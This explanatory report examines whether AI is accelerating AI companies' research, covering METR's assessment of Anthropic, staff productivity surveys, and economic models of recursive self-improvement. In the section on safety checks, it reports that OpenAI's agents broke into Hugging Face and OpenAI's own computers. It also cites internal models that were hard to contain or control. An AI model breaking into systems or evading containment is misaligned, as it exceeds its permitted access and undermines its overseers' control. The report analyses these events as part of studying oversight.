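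A company can remove most of this wait by no longer requiring human approval. *The End of Code Review* (2026) proposes that agents check every change and that people approve only high-risk changes, new architecture and code that regulators care about. StrongDM, a software company, already tells its agents that humans must not review its code, according to Newman and colleagues. Debian, which develops a free operating system, requires human review of every change. Neither policy is evidence of how many faults AI reviewers miss, and a payroll system can tolerate fewer missed faults than a weekend project.

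Some companies have sped up delivery by improving the steps after coding. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify more than doubled the number of changes it merges each month. To cope with the volume, Spotify changed how it tests software, watches for faults and undoes bad releases. Being able to undo a release quickly also makes quick approval safer, because a mistake then affects users for minutes instead of days.

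## Has AI made AI companies' own research faster?

An AI company can merge far more code and still take as long as before to make a better model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the steps involved. Researchers think of an improvement, write tests to judge it, and build the software to try it at scale. They then watch the training for bugs and unsafe behavior, and use one large training run to combine the ideas that worked. A failure at any step can delay the rest.

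AI companies publish four kinds of figures about AI's part in their own research: the share of code that AI writes, the output of each engineer or researcher, the share of research that AI leads, and how fast the models improve. Only the last shows whether the whole process has sped up, though people often quote the other three as evidence of faster progress.

### Code and output per person

Anthropic's figure of more than 80% for May 2026 is the share of lines merged into its production code that it can trace to Claude. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code. The figure is conservative because the tracing has gaps and some of the other lines come from automatic tools, not people. The company's leaders have estimated 90% or more, a figure that includes scripts and experimental code.

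The share of code that Claude writes is weak evidence of how fast engineers work. If an engineer spends as long checking Claude's code as they would have spent writing it themselves, the share rises but the work isn't finished any sooner.

Output per person is a better measure. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of those lines, the remaining 20% was 1.6 times an engineer's entire daily output in 2024. Anthropic's engineers are probably not writing more code by hand than they did then, since one reported writing none for about five months. So either Claude's share is closer to 90% or other tools produced much of the rest.

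Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines regardless of quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that it still implies a large gain. If the new lines are as good and as concise as the old ones, a researcher's effective output more than doubles under all the standard economic models in Kwa's analysis. Others at METR disagree, and the assumption that the new code is as concise is generous.

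Anthropic also polled 130 members of its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, as they would with no AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is more skeptical of the estimate, because its author thinks a gain that large would bring very advanced AI much closer. METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and coarse answer options, and found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no."

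*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the staff's estimates had risen to an average of twelvefold by October. The staff gave these estimates as emoji reactions in informal polls, and METR treated them as very loose evidence.

OpenAI reports that in mid-August its research organization used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labor, up from less than one before June. This figure counts all the time agents spend running, including time spent on ideas that fail. The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. But OpenAI's supply of computing power had also grown a lot, which lets researchers run more experiments whether people or agents write the code.

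### Research that AI leads

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work and at least "collaborates" on more than 90%, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). On the scale Anthropic used, which comes from the research group Epoch AI, AI leads a task if it completes most of it from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves.

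Suppose the 26% used to take 26% of the company's working time, and now takes none. By Amdahl's law, research would then be 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. The actual gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work. It could also be smaller, because someone has to supervise what Claude leads, and the experiments still take time to run.

AI agents still need substantial supervision. OpenAI found that, over six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the tasks that its agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. Researchers used the agents mostly for code, technical help and monitoring training runs, and hardly at all for high-level planning.

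### How fast are Anthropic's models improving?

Anthropic's August risk report estimates that AI has made the company significantly faster overall, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace of progress as an early warning of recursive self-improvement. SiliconANGLE reported that the company was less confident than before that it had not reached that point.

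METR also read a private version of the report, in which the margin was thinner. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the real figure could plausibly be above two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

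The most thorough outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From mid-August to late October, METR's staff studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds an estimate that includes other companies' models.

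| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2×, though 1.3× or 3× would not have surprised the team |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9× (confidence interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
| Anthropic's index, other analysis choices | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Index with all developers' models included | 1.4× |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The results also depend on METR's assumption about how difficulty is distributed across tasks, and most alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The lower figure of 1.4 may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. It may also mean that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

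Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up. METR had the right to say where a redaction mattered, and did so, but its judgment rests partly on evidence that outside readers can't evaluate.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, but that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025.

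This guess helps reconcile METR's estimate with Anthropic's. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2. AI would then have made research 2 / 1.2 = about 1.67 times as fast. So Anthropic can be improving its models twice as fast as before even though AI has not doubled the speed of its research.

The interviews suggest that the acceleration had more than one cause. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they try many more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration came from AI, although they know the work best.

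Progress has also accelerated before for other reasons. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, ten months before Claude Code existed. The acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and with greater use of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results. A new way of training can therefore nearly double the pace without AI doing much of the research.

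Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability. Progress had sped up on three of them, and two separate straight lines fitted those three best. This means progress rose once to a faster, steady pace, rather than continuing to accelerate as it would in an intelligence explosion. The change came with reasoning models, so the analysis can't establish how coding agents have affected the pace since.

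Trends like these depend on which models one compares. Anthropic says that the length of tasks AI can complete has been doubling every four months, down from seven. It gives three examples from its own models: four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and twelve hours a year after that. The length grew about 22-fold in the first year, doubling every 2.7 months, and 8-fold in the second, doubling every four months. Three models are too few to show that progress slowed down, but these examples don't illustrate the acceleration Anthropic describes.

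METR found that neither computing power nor data was a bottleneck for Anthropic's progress, though both might become one. It also understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described early signs of such contributions.

### Google's steady trend

In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for its new model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Some parts of the process were becoming automated, but people remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of Google's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and Argon scored above the trend.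 Google credited this to more computing power and organizational investment.

A few weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), this meant that AI was helping scientists design, train and debug its successors. That is a much weaker sense of the term than Anthropic's.

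Both statements can be true. Suppose a company's index rises 10 points a year, and the next 10 points take 30% more work because the easy improvements are gone. With the same staff and tools, those points would take almost 16 months. If AI makes the staff 30% more productive, the points take 12 months again. The index rises no faster than before, but without AI it would have risen more slowly.

Timing could also explain part of the difference, because gains made in the autumn would barely show in a trend measured by October. Google attributes Argon's high score to computing power and investment, not AI's help, which is harder to reconcile with Kavukcuoglu's remark. Kavukcuoglu also gave no figure for how much AI had contributed, so the October report is better evidence about the pace.

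Google's steady trend means that a company can let AI write most of its code without its models improving any faster. It doesn't refute METR's findings at Anthropic, because the companies may use AI differently and their indexes may measure different things.

Companies could help separate these explanations by reporting how much less computing power they need each year to reach the same result, how their researchers divide their time, and how much of their research budget goes to computers instead of wages. If researchers now spend most of their week choosing experiments and waiting for results, faster coding will do little to speed up their research.

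### Do new models arrive sooner?

The public dates of major releases are poor evidence of the pace of research. OpenAI took 29 months to go from GPT-4 to GPT-5, then published its safety documentation for GPT-6 about 13 months later. Google released Gemini 2 in December 2024, Gemini 3 in November 2025 and Gemini 4 by October 2026, so its main version number still goes up about once a year.

The companies choose which models get a new number, and both released important models between the numbered ones. The size of the improvement also varies from one release to the next.

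Public releases also leave out models that companies keep internal. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic did not plan to release an internal model that appeared stronger than its best public one. METR avoided this problem by using the date a model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. This measure can show research speeding up even when customers wait longer for the next release.

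### Can AI do open-ended research?

Benchmarks mostly contain tasks that a program can grade, and AI has become extremely good at these. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. Anthropic warns against treating these speedups as gains in real training, because they depend on how inefficient the original code was.

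In a more open-ended test, Anthropic had a group of Claude agents investigate whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant matching the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. The agents devised all their own experiments and reached 97%.

The agents used a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of computing power. Two people working 40-hour weeks would have spent about 80 hours, so the agents used roughly ten times as many, though they could work in parallel. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The experiment shows that agents can do a whole project when someone has already decided what counts as success.

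Choosing a direction seems to be harder for AI models. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which its researchers had taken a detour, and asked various Claude models to propose the next step after seeing only the work up to that point. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. Mythos Preview beat the human choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025.

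But Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher's choice was poor. In another 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. If one in ten of the researcher's decisions were poor, a model with these success rates would improve on the researcher about 24% of the time. It would do so half the time only if about two thirds of the decisions were poor. AI is already useful as a second opinion and is improving, but these results don't yet justify letting it choose the direction alone.

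Outside testers are finding it harder to measure how quickly AI models are improving, because a test can no longer show this once models can complete nearly every task in it. METR could say only that Mythos Preview handles tasks of "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what its test can measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that the abilities useful for AI research are getting harder to measure.

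### Safety checks and delays

Human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. The company now has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change. In a retrospective test, that reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that got past human review and caused past incidents on the company's website.

At OpenAI, a researcher who posts under the name roon wrote that staff have to use a second copy of the company's Astra model to read the first copy's work. One or two model generations earlier, people still read the code themselves. Bodkin and colleagues want independent auditors to ask researchers to explain their own projects without AI help, and to stop the work if the researchers can't. They estimate that a three-month trial with about 22 audits would take roughly 150 hours of the company's staff time, not counting the time needed to set up the auditors'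 access. That is little time for a large laboratory, but a failed audit could delay a project for much longer.

Companies must also check that their models are safe to train and use. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release while it strengthened its test environments and monitoring. On August 7 it restricted its Astra model again because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical hacking abilities.

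The second restriction delayed one model for safety work, but researchers worked around the delay. In the following week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the workloads OpenAI tracked, and researchers offset about 85% of that drop by moving computing power to other models.

Anthropic has announced a longer delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the effect and gave a median estimate that dangerous capabilities would arrive only two to three days later. This is only a modeled estimate, but OpenAI's experience makes it believable that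 research is delayed much less than the training run.

Withholding a finished model can have an even smaller effect on research. Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, which had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

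The Air Force could not train pilots in the T-7A while engineers were still testing its ejection seat. An AI company, by contrast, can use an unreleased model to write code and run experiments for the next one. A failed safety check can therefore delay a model's release for months without stopping the model from speeding up the company's research. Under a rule Anthropic is trying, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

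## What do economic models say about bottlenecks in automated AI research?

Economists and AI researchers have modeled whether recursive self-improvement would accelerate with each round or hit a bottleneck. Most of these models assume a fixed stock of chips, because a company can use better software almost immediately, while new chip factories take years to build.

### The software feedback loop

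Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson describe a feedback loop in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), starting from the point when AI can do every task in AI research. Better software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers improve the software further. But each improvement is harder to find than the last, because researchers find the easy ones first.

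In one example, a single AI writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AIs. The pace of progress after that depends on how many more papers each further doubling needs.

| Doubling | AIs at work | Papers, if each doubling needs 3× as many | Months | Papers, if each needs 1.5× as many | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
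| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

If each doubling requires three times as many papers as the last, progress slows down. If it requires only one and a half times as many, any number of doublings fits into eight months, at least until the software approaches some physical limit. The dividing line is twice as many papers, because the number of AIs also doubles each time.

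Eth and Davidson summarize this balance in a number, r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. In their model:

Length of each doubling / length of the one before = 2^(1/r − 1)

Progress accelerates if r is above 1. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but progress could still be very fast for a while. If the first doubling took a month, software would double five times in ten months, a 32-fold gain.

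### How large is r?

People still do much of the research today, so we can estimate r by comparing how fast software improves with how fast the number of researchers grows. Eth and Davidson report five such estimates from Epoch AI: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. They consider the image recognition estimate the most relevant, but its plausible range is 0.8 to 2.4.

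They then raise their best guess for r to between 1 and 4, because the estimates mostly leave out improvements made after training and entirely new abilities, each of which might double r. But computing power grew throughout the period along with the number of researchers, which allowed more experiments. With fixed hardware, their best guess falls to between 0.5 and 2. These adjustments are judgments, and each is large enough to move r from one side of 1 to the other.

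A newer review, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), cites central estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If r stayed in that range after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Eth and Davidson co-wrote the review, so it is not an independent check on their reasoning.

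### Scarce chips and long training runs

Eth and Davidson offer several replies to the objection that AI researchers would run out of computing power for experiments. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. Companies can also learn from small experiments: OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. And AI researchers could find bugs before an experiment starts, choose experiments more carefully and stop each one as soon as the result is clear. These replies are reasonable, but the first two depend on whether small experiments are good enough, which nobody knows yet.

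Training runs are a different problem because they take calendar time, which can be three months or more according to Chan and colleagues. Eth and Davidson reply that a company can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten its runs. If software becomes 30 times as efficient, the company can cut a two-month run to 20 days and still train a model with ten times as much effective computing power. They conclude that long training runs would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

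*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models what happens if the development cycle stays the same length. R is the research productivity that an improvement feeds back, divided by how much harder further progress has become. If R is 2 and it takes six months to turn an improvement into a better working model, the extra gain from that improvement can double no faster than every six months, however much research the company does in the meantime. If R is 1.5, doubling takes at least ten months. In Burtsev's model, a long cycle therefore slows acceleration without stopping it, and acceleration stops when a research approach starts to run out of improvements and R falls below 1.

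Burtsev also shows that fast progress is poor evidence of a strong loop. A company can progress quickly by spending more on people and chips while R is still below 1, and R can rise above 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate.

### Unlimited labor, limited computing power

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one input can replace another. Suppose AI research needs labor and computing power in equal measure, and both start at 1. A standard formula for research output is:

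Output = (0.5 × labor^ρ + 0.5 × computing power^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (elasticity − 1) / elasticity

With computing power fixed at 1, an elasticity of 0.5 makes ρ equal to −1. As labor grows without limit, labor^(−1) shrinks toward zero, so output approaches 1 / 0.5 = 2. If the elasticity is 0.8, ρ is −0.25 and output approaches 0.5^(−4) = 16. The table shows the limits for other elasticities.

| Elasticity | Output with 10× labor | 100× labor | 1,000,000× labor | Unlimited labor |
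|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 250,000 | No limit |

Any elasticity below 1 sets a ceiling on how much extra labor can raise output, but that ceiling can be low enough to end the acceleration almost at once or so high that other limits matter first. The ceiling also depends on the weights. If computing power had a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.5, unlimited labor at an elasticity of 0.8 would raise output only 2.4-fold.

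### Two estimates from the same four companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) show that if the elasticity is below 1 and the number of chips is fixed, research effort has a ceiling. Ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress eventually slows. The only exception is if ideas become easier to find as technology advances. In that case, people could have caused an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible. If the elasticity is above 1, scarce chips alone cannot stop an explosion, and the outcome depends on the same balance that r describes.

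They estimated the elasticity for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024, a period when wages rose relative to the price of computing. The more a company responds to that change by buying computing power instead of labor, the more easily one can presumably replace the other.

The estimated elasticity was 2.58 when the input was raw computing power, and −0.10 when the input was the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest models. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

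The same purchases can support both answers. Suppose the price of computing falls to a tenth of what it was, while training a company's best model comes to take 100 times as much computing. An experiment of that size now costs ten times as much as before. The company keeps the same number of researchers at the same wages and buys 100 times as much computing. It has bought far more of an input that became cheaper, so computing seems to replace labor easily. But it is also running the same number of large experiments at ten times the price, so the company seems unable to do without them.

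The low estimate has a serious weakness because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for the computing power used in research and assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training. That assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, so the data could hardly have shown a company cutting back on them. The high estimate is also uncertain. It falls below the threshold, to 0.89, when they calculate the price of computing differently, although with equal weights the ceiling would still be about 300-fold.

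To settle the matter, researchers need to know whether small experiments reliably predict what works in the largest models, and how much more a team achieves with extra labor but no extra chips. Whitfill and Wu plan randomized trials. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests giving teams random amounts of labor and computing power, possibly with AI agents as the labor to save money. It also suggests the cheaper option of asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

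The survey would probably not settle much, because few managers could guess precisely enough. In the formula above, doubling labor raises output by 33% if the elasticity is 0.5, by 41% if it is 1 and by 46% if it is 2. With 100 times as much labor, output would be 2, 10 or 30 times as high, which are easy to tell apart. A company can run an experiment at that scale by starting more agents, though it could not hire enough researchers to do so.

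### The tasks that AI can't do

A company may also lack the right kind of labor if AI can do only some research tasks. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models how much improvements in AI speed up research on a given budget. The speedup depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the slowest tasks hold back the rest. Jones represents the strength of bottlenecks with a parameter set to −1 in the main examples, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks and to Amdahl's law.

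In these examples, machines initially account for a third of the research budget and people for two thirds. If the machines became infinitely productive at their present tasks, research would go 2.25 times as fast. If AI also took over a quarter of the human tasks and was infinitely productive at them, research would go at most 4 times as fast. If it took over 90% of the human tasks, the limit would be 225 times. For a tenfold gain, AI has to take over more than half of the human tasks, however productive it is at the tasks it does.

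These limits are higher than Amdahl's law alone gives, because Jones assumes the company can move money between tasks. When the machines' third of the work no longer takes any time or money, the other two thirds takes as long as before, which gives a factor of 1.5. The company can then spend the machines' third of the budget on people, which gives another factor of 1.5, for a total of 2.25. The limit of 225 is 15 × 15 for the same reason. The tasks left to people used to take a fifteenth of the budget, and now the company spends the whole budget on them.

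But that second factor of 15 assumes that 15 times as many people would do the remaining tasks 15 times as fast. Brooks's experience with OS/360 suggests they wouldn't. If the extra people didn't help at all, the limit would be 15 instead of 225.

Jones's budget also differs from that of an AI company, which spends a lot on experiments. Suppose a third of the budget goes to people and two thirds to experiments. If AI does 90% of the people's work for free but experiments don't get cheaper, Jones's formula gives a speed-up of only about 2. This case is pessimistic, because better researchers would presumably waste fewer experiments.

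The evidence for a value of −1 comes from an earlier study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor of how research teams combine people of different ability. Jones thinks the principle carries over to machines, and gives an example from economics. A computer can take a minute to invert a matrix that would take a person a lifetime by hand, but economists don't understand the economy millions of times faster than before.

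In Jones's model, bottlenecks reduce the maximum speedup that AI can bring to research. The model does not include AI that improves itself, so we cannot use it to tell whether the acceleration would continue.

### What if AI keeps taking over more tasks?

Jones's ceiling rises as people's share of the tasks shrinks. With bottlenecks as strong as Jones assumes, cutting that share from 10% to 1% raises the ceiling a hundredfold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) includes this effect in a feedback loop in which AI never takes over every task.

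Progress keeps accelerating in this model only if AI takes over tasks fast enough and the compute needed to run it falls fast enough. If only the compute requirement falls, the tasks that humans still do limit progress. If AI only learns new tasks, the company has to spread the same chips over more of them, so each task gets fewer AI researchers.

Tadepalli gives each of these conditions a return that must exceed 1, much like r. The return is 3.45 for taking over tasks (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. So in this model, human tasks stop the acceleration only if AI takes them over too slowly, and the efficiency condition fails more often.

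The 49% is not the chance of an actual explosion. Tadepalli leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, and including it would lower the figure if large experiments are essential. The model also holds the number of chips fixed, though companies will probably keep buying more.

### Dividing the work among a million researchers

Even a company with enough chips and fully capable AI has to divide research among its AI researchers and combine their results. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that the standard models leave this problem out. Unlike a second factory making the same robot, a second team writing the same paper adds nothing. Most models allow for some duplication but still assume that a company with enough researchers can reach any speed of progress.

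Trammell considers this implausible, and gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. Engineers have to find improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over. No number of engineers with today's tools could do this in ten minutes. A good enough simulator would let them test many changes at once, and Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology". Software that coordinates a team of AI agents is another example. Progress then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them all at once.

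What happens after AI takes over all research depends on how fast this technology improves.

| Speed at which parallelization technology improves | Result |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research inputs grow | An explosion, as in the standard models |
| More slowly than research inputs, but faster than the technology being researched | A slower explosion |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Faster progress, but no indefinite acceleration |

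So the same bottleneck can be harmless, delay the explosion or prevent it. We can't use estimates of r to tell these cases apart, because they come from a period when companies had too few researchers rather than too few ways to use them.

AI agents may be much easier to coordinate than people, since new ones can start work immediately and share records quickly. Trammell therefore expects that switching from people to AI could bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work at once. But copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots, so a thousand of them may pursue the same few ideas. Extra agents also can't shorten the steps in an experiment that have to happen one after another.

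Trammell proposes an experiment in which researchers give larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, for the same length of time. The time is fixed because over a longer period the remaining improvements also get harder to find. Suppose 10 agents cut the training cost by 10%, 100 agents by 18% and 1,000 agents by 19%. Nearly all the benefit of parallel work would come from the first 100 agents. Researchers could then improve the coordination software and repeat the test to see whether 1,000 agents had become more useful.

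This would be an inexpensive way to learn about coordination, but it would reveal less about waiting, because a small model trains much faster than the large ones AI companies sell.

### How close is self-sustaining acceleration?

Cunningham and colleagues first released their paper in July 2026 and tried to connect the whole loop to data. They call acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs, such as people and chips. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

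Return to research × effect of AI capability on research × effect of software efficiency on AI capability > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. It is assumed to be 1, because both have roughly tripled every year. The effect of software efficiency on capability, measured using the Epoch Capabilities Index, is assumed to be 6.5. The effect of capability on research productivity then has to exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

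Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If AI made Anthropic's staff four times as productive over that range, as they reported, each point added 4^(1/16) − 1 = 9% to their productivity. A gain of 15% a point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is too high, and labor is only one input to research, but they also think the gain per point has been growing.

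The 15% threshold depends heavily on how fast software improves. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold yearly gain but also list an estimate of tenfold. The higher figure would raise the return to research to ln 10 / ln 3 = 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, so a gain of 9% would be enough. But since companies began using AI agents, research effort may have grown much faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold again. Tadepalli finds that existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, the largest source of uncertainty about an explosion. The calculation identifies the numbers that matter but is too rough to show which side of the threshold AI companies are on.

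Bottlenecks in people, data or computing power would weaken one of the links in the loop, so acceleration could begin and later stop. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". For example, if training a model involves two processes that use equal resources and AI can improve only one, Amdahl's law limits the overall gain to a factor of two. AI might also improve quickly at work that a program can check, such as making code run faster, without getting much better at other work.

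More chips could relieve some bottlenecks. Better AI earns money, which pays for more computing power, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If labor became unlimited and the elasticity of substitution between labor and computing power were 0.5, research effort would jump once and then grow only as fast as the chip supply. That is close to the threefold yearly growth that Cunningham and colleagues assume for recent research effort, so progress would eventually return to roughly its present growth rate.

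Two METR researchers who co-wrote the paper said in a note about it that they don't find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They consider the effect of AI capability on research the most uncertain link. A trial could measure this effect by giving researchers AI models of different strengths and comparing how much they achieve.

The paper also calculates this effect from a company's budget. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers by a number that describes the extent to which better AI can replace more AI. Older estimates of that number range from 0.15 to 0.3. For the effect to reach the threshold of 0.15, a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI researchers, or about a quarter if software improves tenfold a year. Cunningham and colleagues found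 no public data on how much any company spends on this.

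## Is AI research enough like aircraft, chips and software for the comparison to hold?

Nobody has yet measured how strongly bottlenecks limit AI research, so people who expect them to matter often argue from other kinds of engineering. Their argument has three premises:

1. Integration, verification and coordination held back complex projects while better tools sped up the rest of the work.
2. AI research depends on integration, verification and coordination too.
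3. AI will not speed up these kinds of work as much as it speeds up everything else.

If all three are true, AI research will speed up less than the gains on individual tasks suggest. We can't work out from this argument how much less, and an AI company could still make five years of progress in one.

History supports the first premise only in part. Rocket-sled tests held up the T-7A for years, and verification takes about half the time on a typical custom-chip project. But many projects were slow because customers had asked for more, and carmakers cut development times largely by reorganizing the work. These bottlenecks are common, but companies have sometimes removed them.

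### Two earlier versions of the argument

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson asked readers to imagine investing in a company called UberTool. The company plans to build tools that help improve each other, and to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the thought experiment and the long argument that followed.

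The closest real case Hanson knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build better tools, then use those tools to build even better ones. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools did not seem to have made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson's explanation was that a useful tool needs "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

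Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, put more weight on how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve further. He thought this helped explain why human brains took over the world and Douglas Engelbart's team, which invented the computer mouse, didn't. A mouse makes an engineer slightly faster but doesn't improve the engineer's mind, while a better AI model may do the next round of research itself.

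Engelbart is a single case, and the loss of funding may explain much of it. Hanson seems to have been right about small insights. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the past decade's gains in AI efficiency to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. But a company that can run a million AI researchers might not need an outside community to find those small changes.

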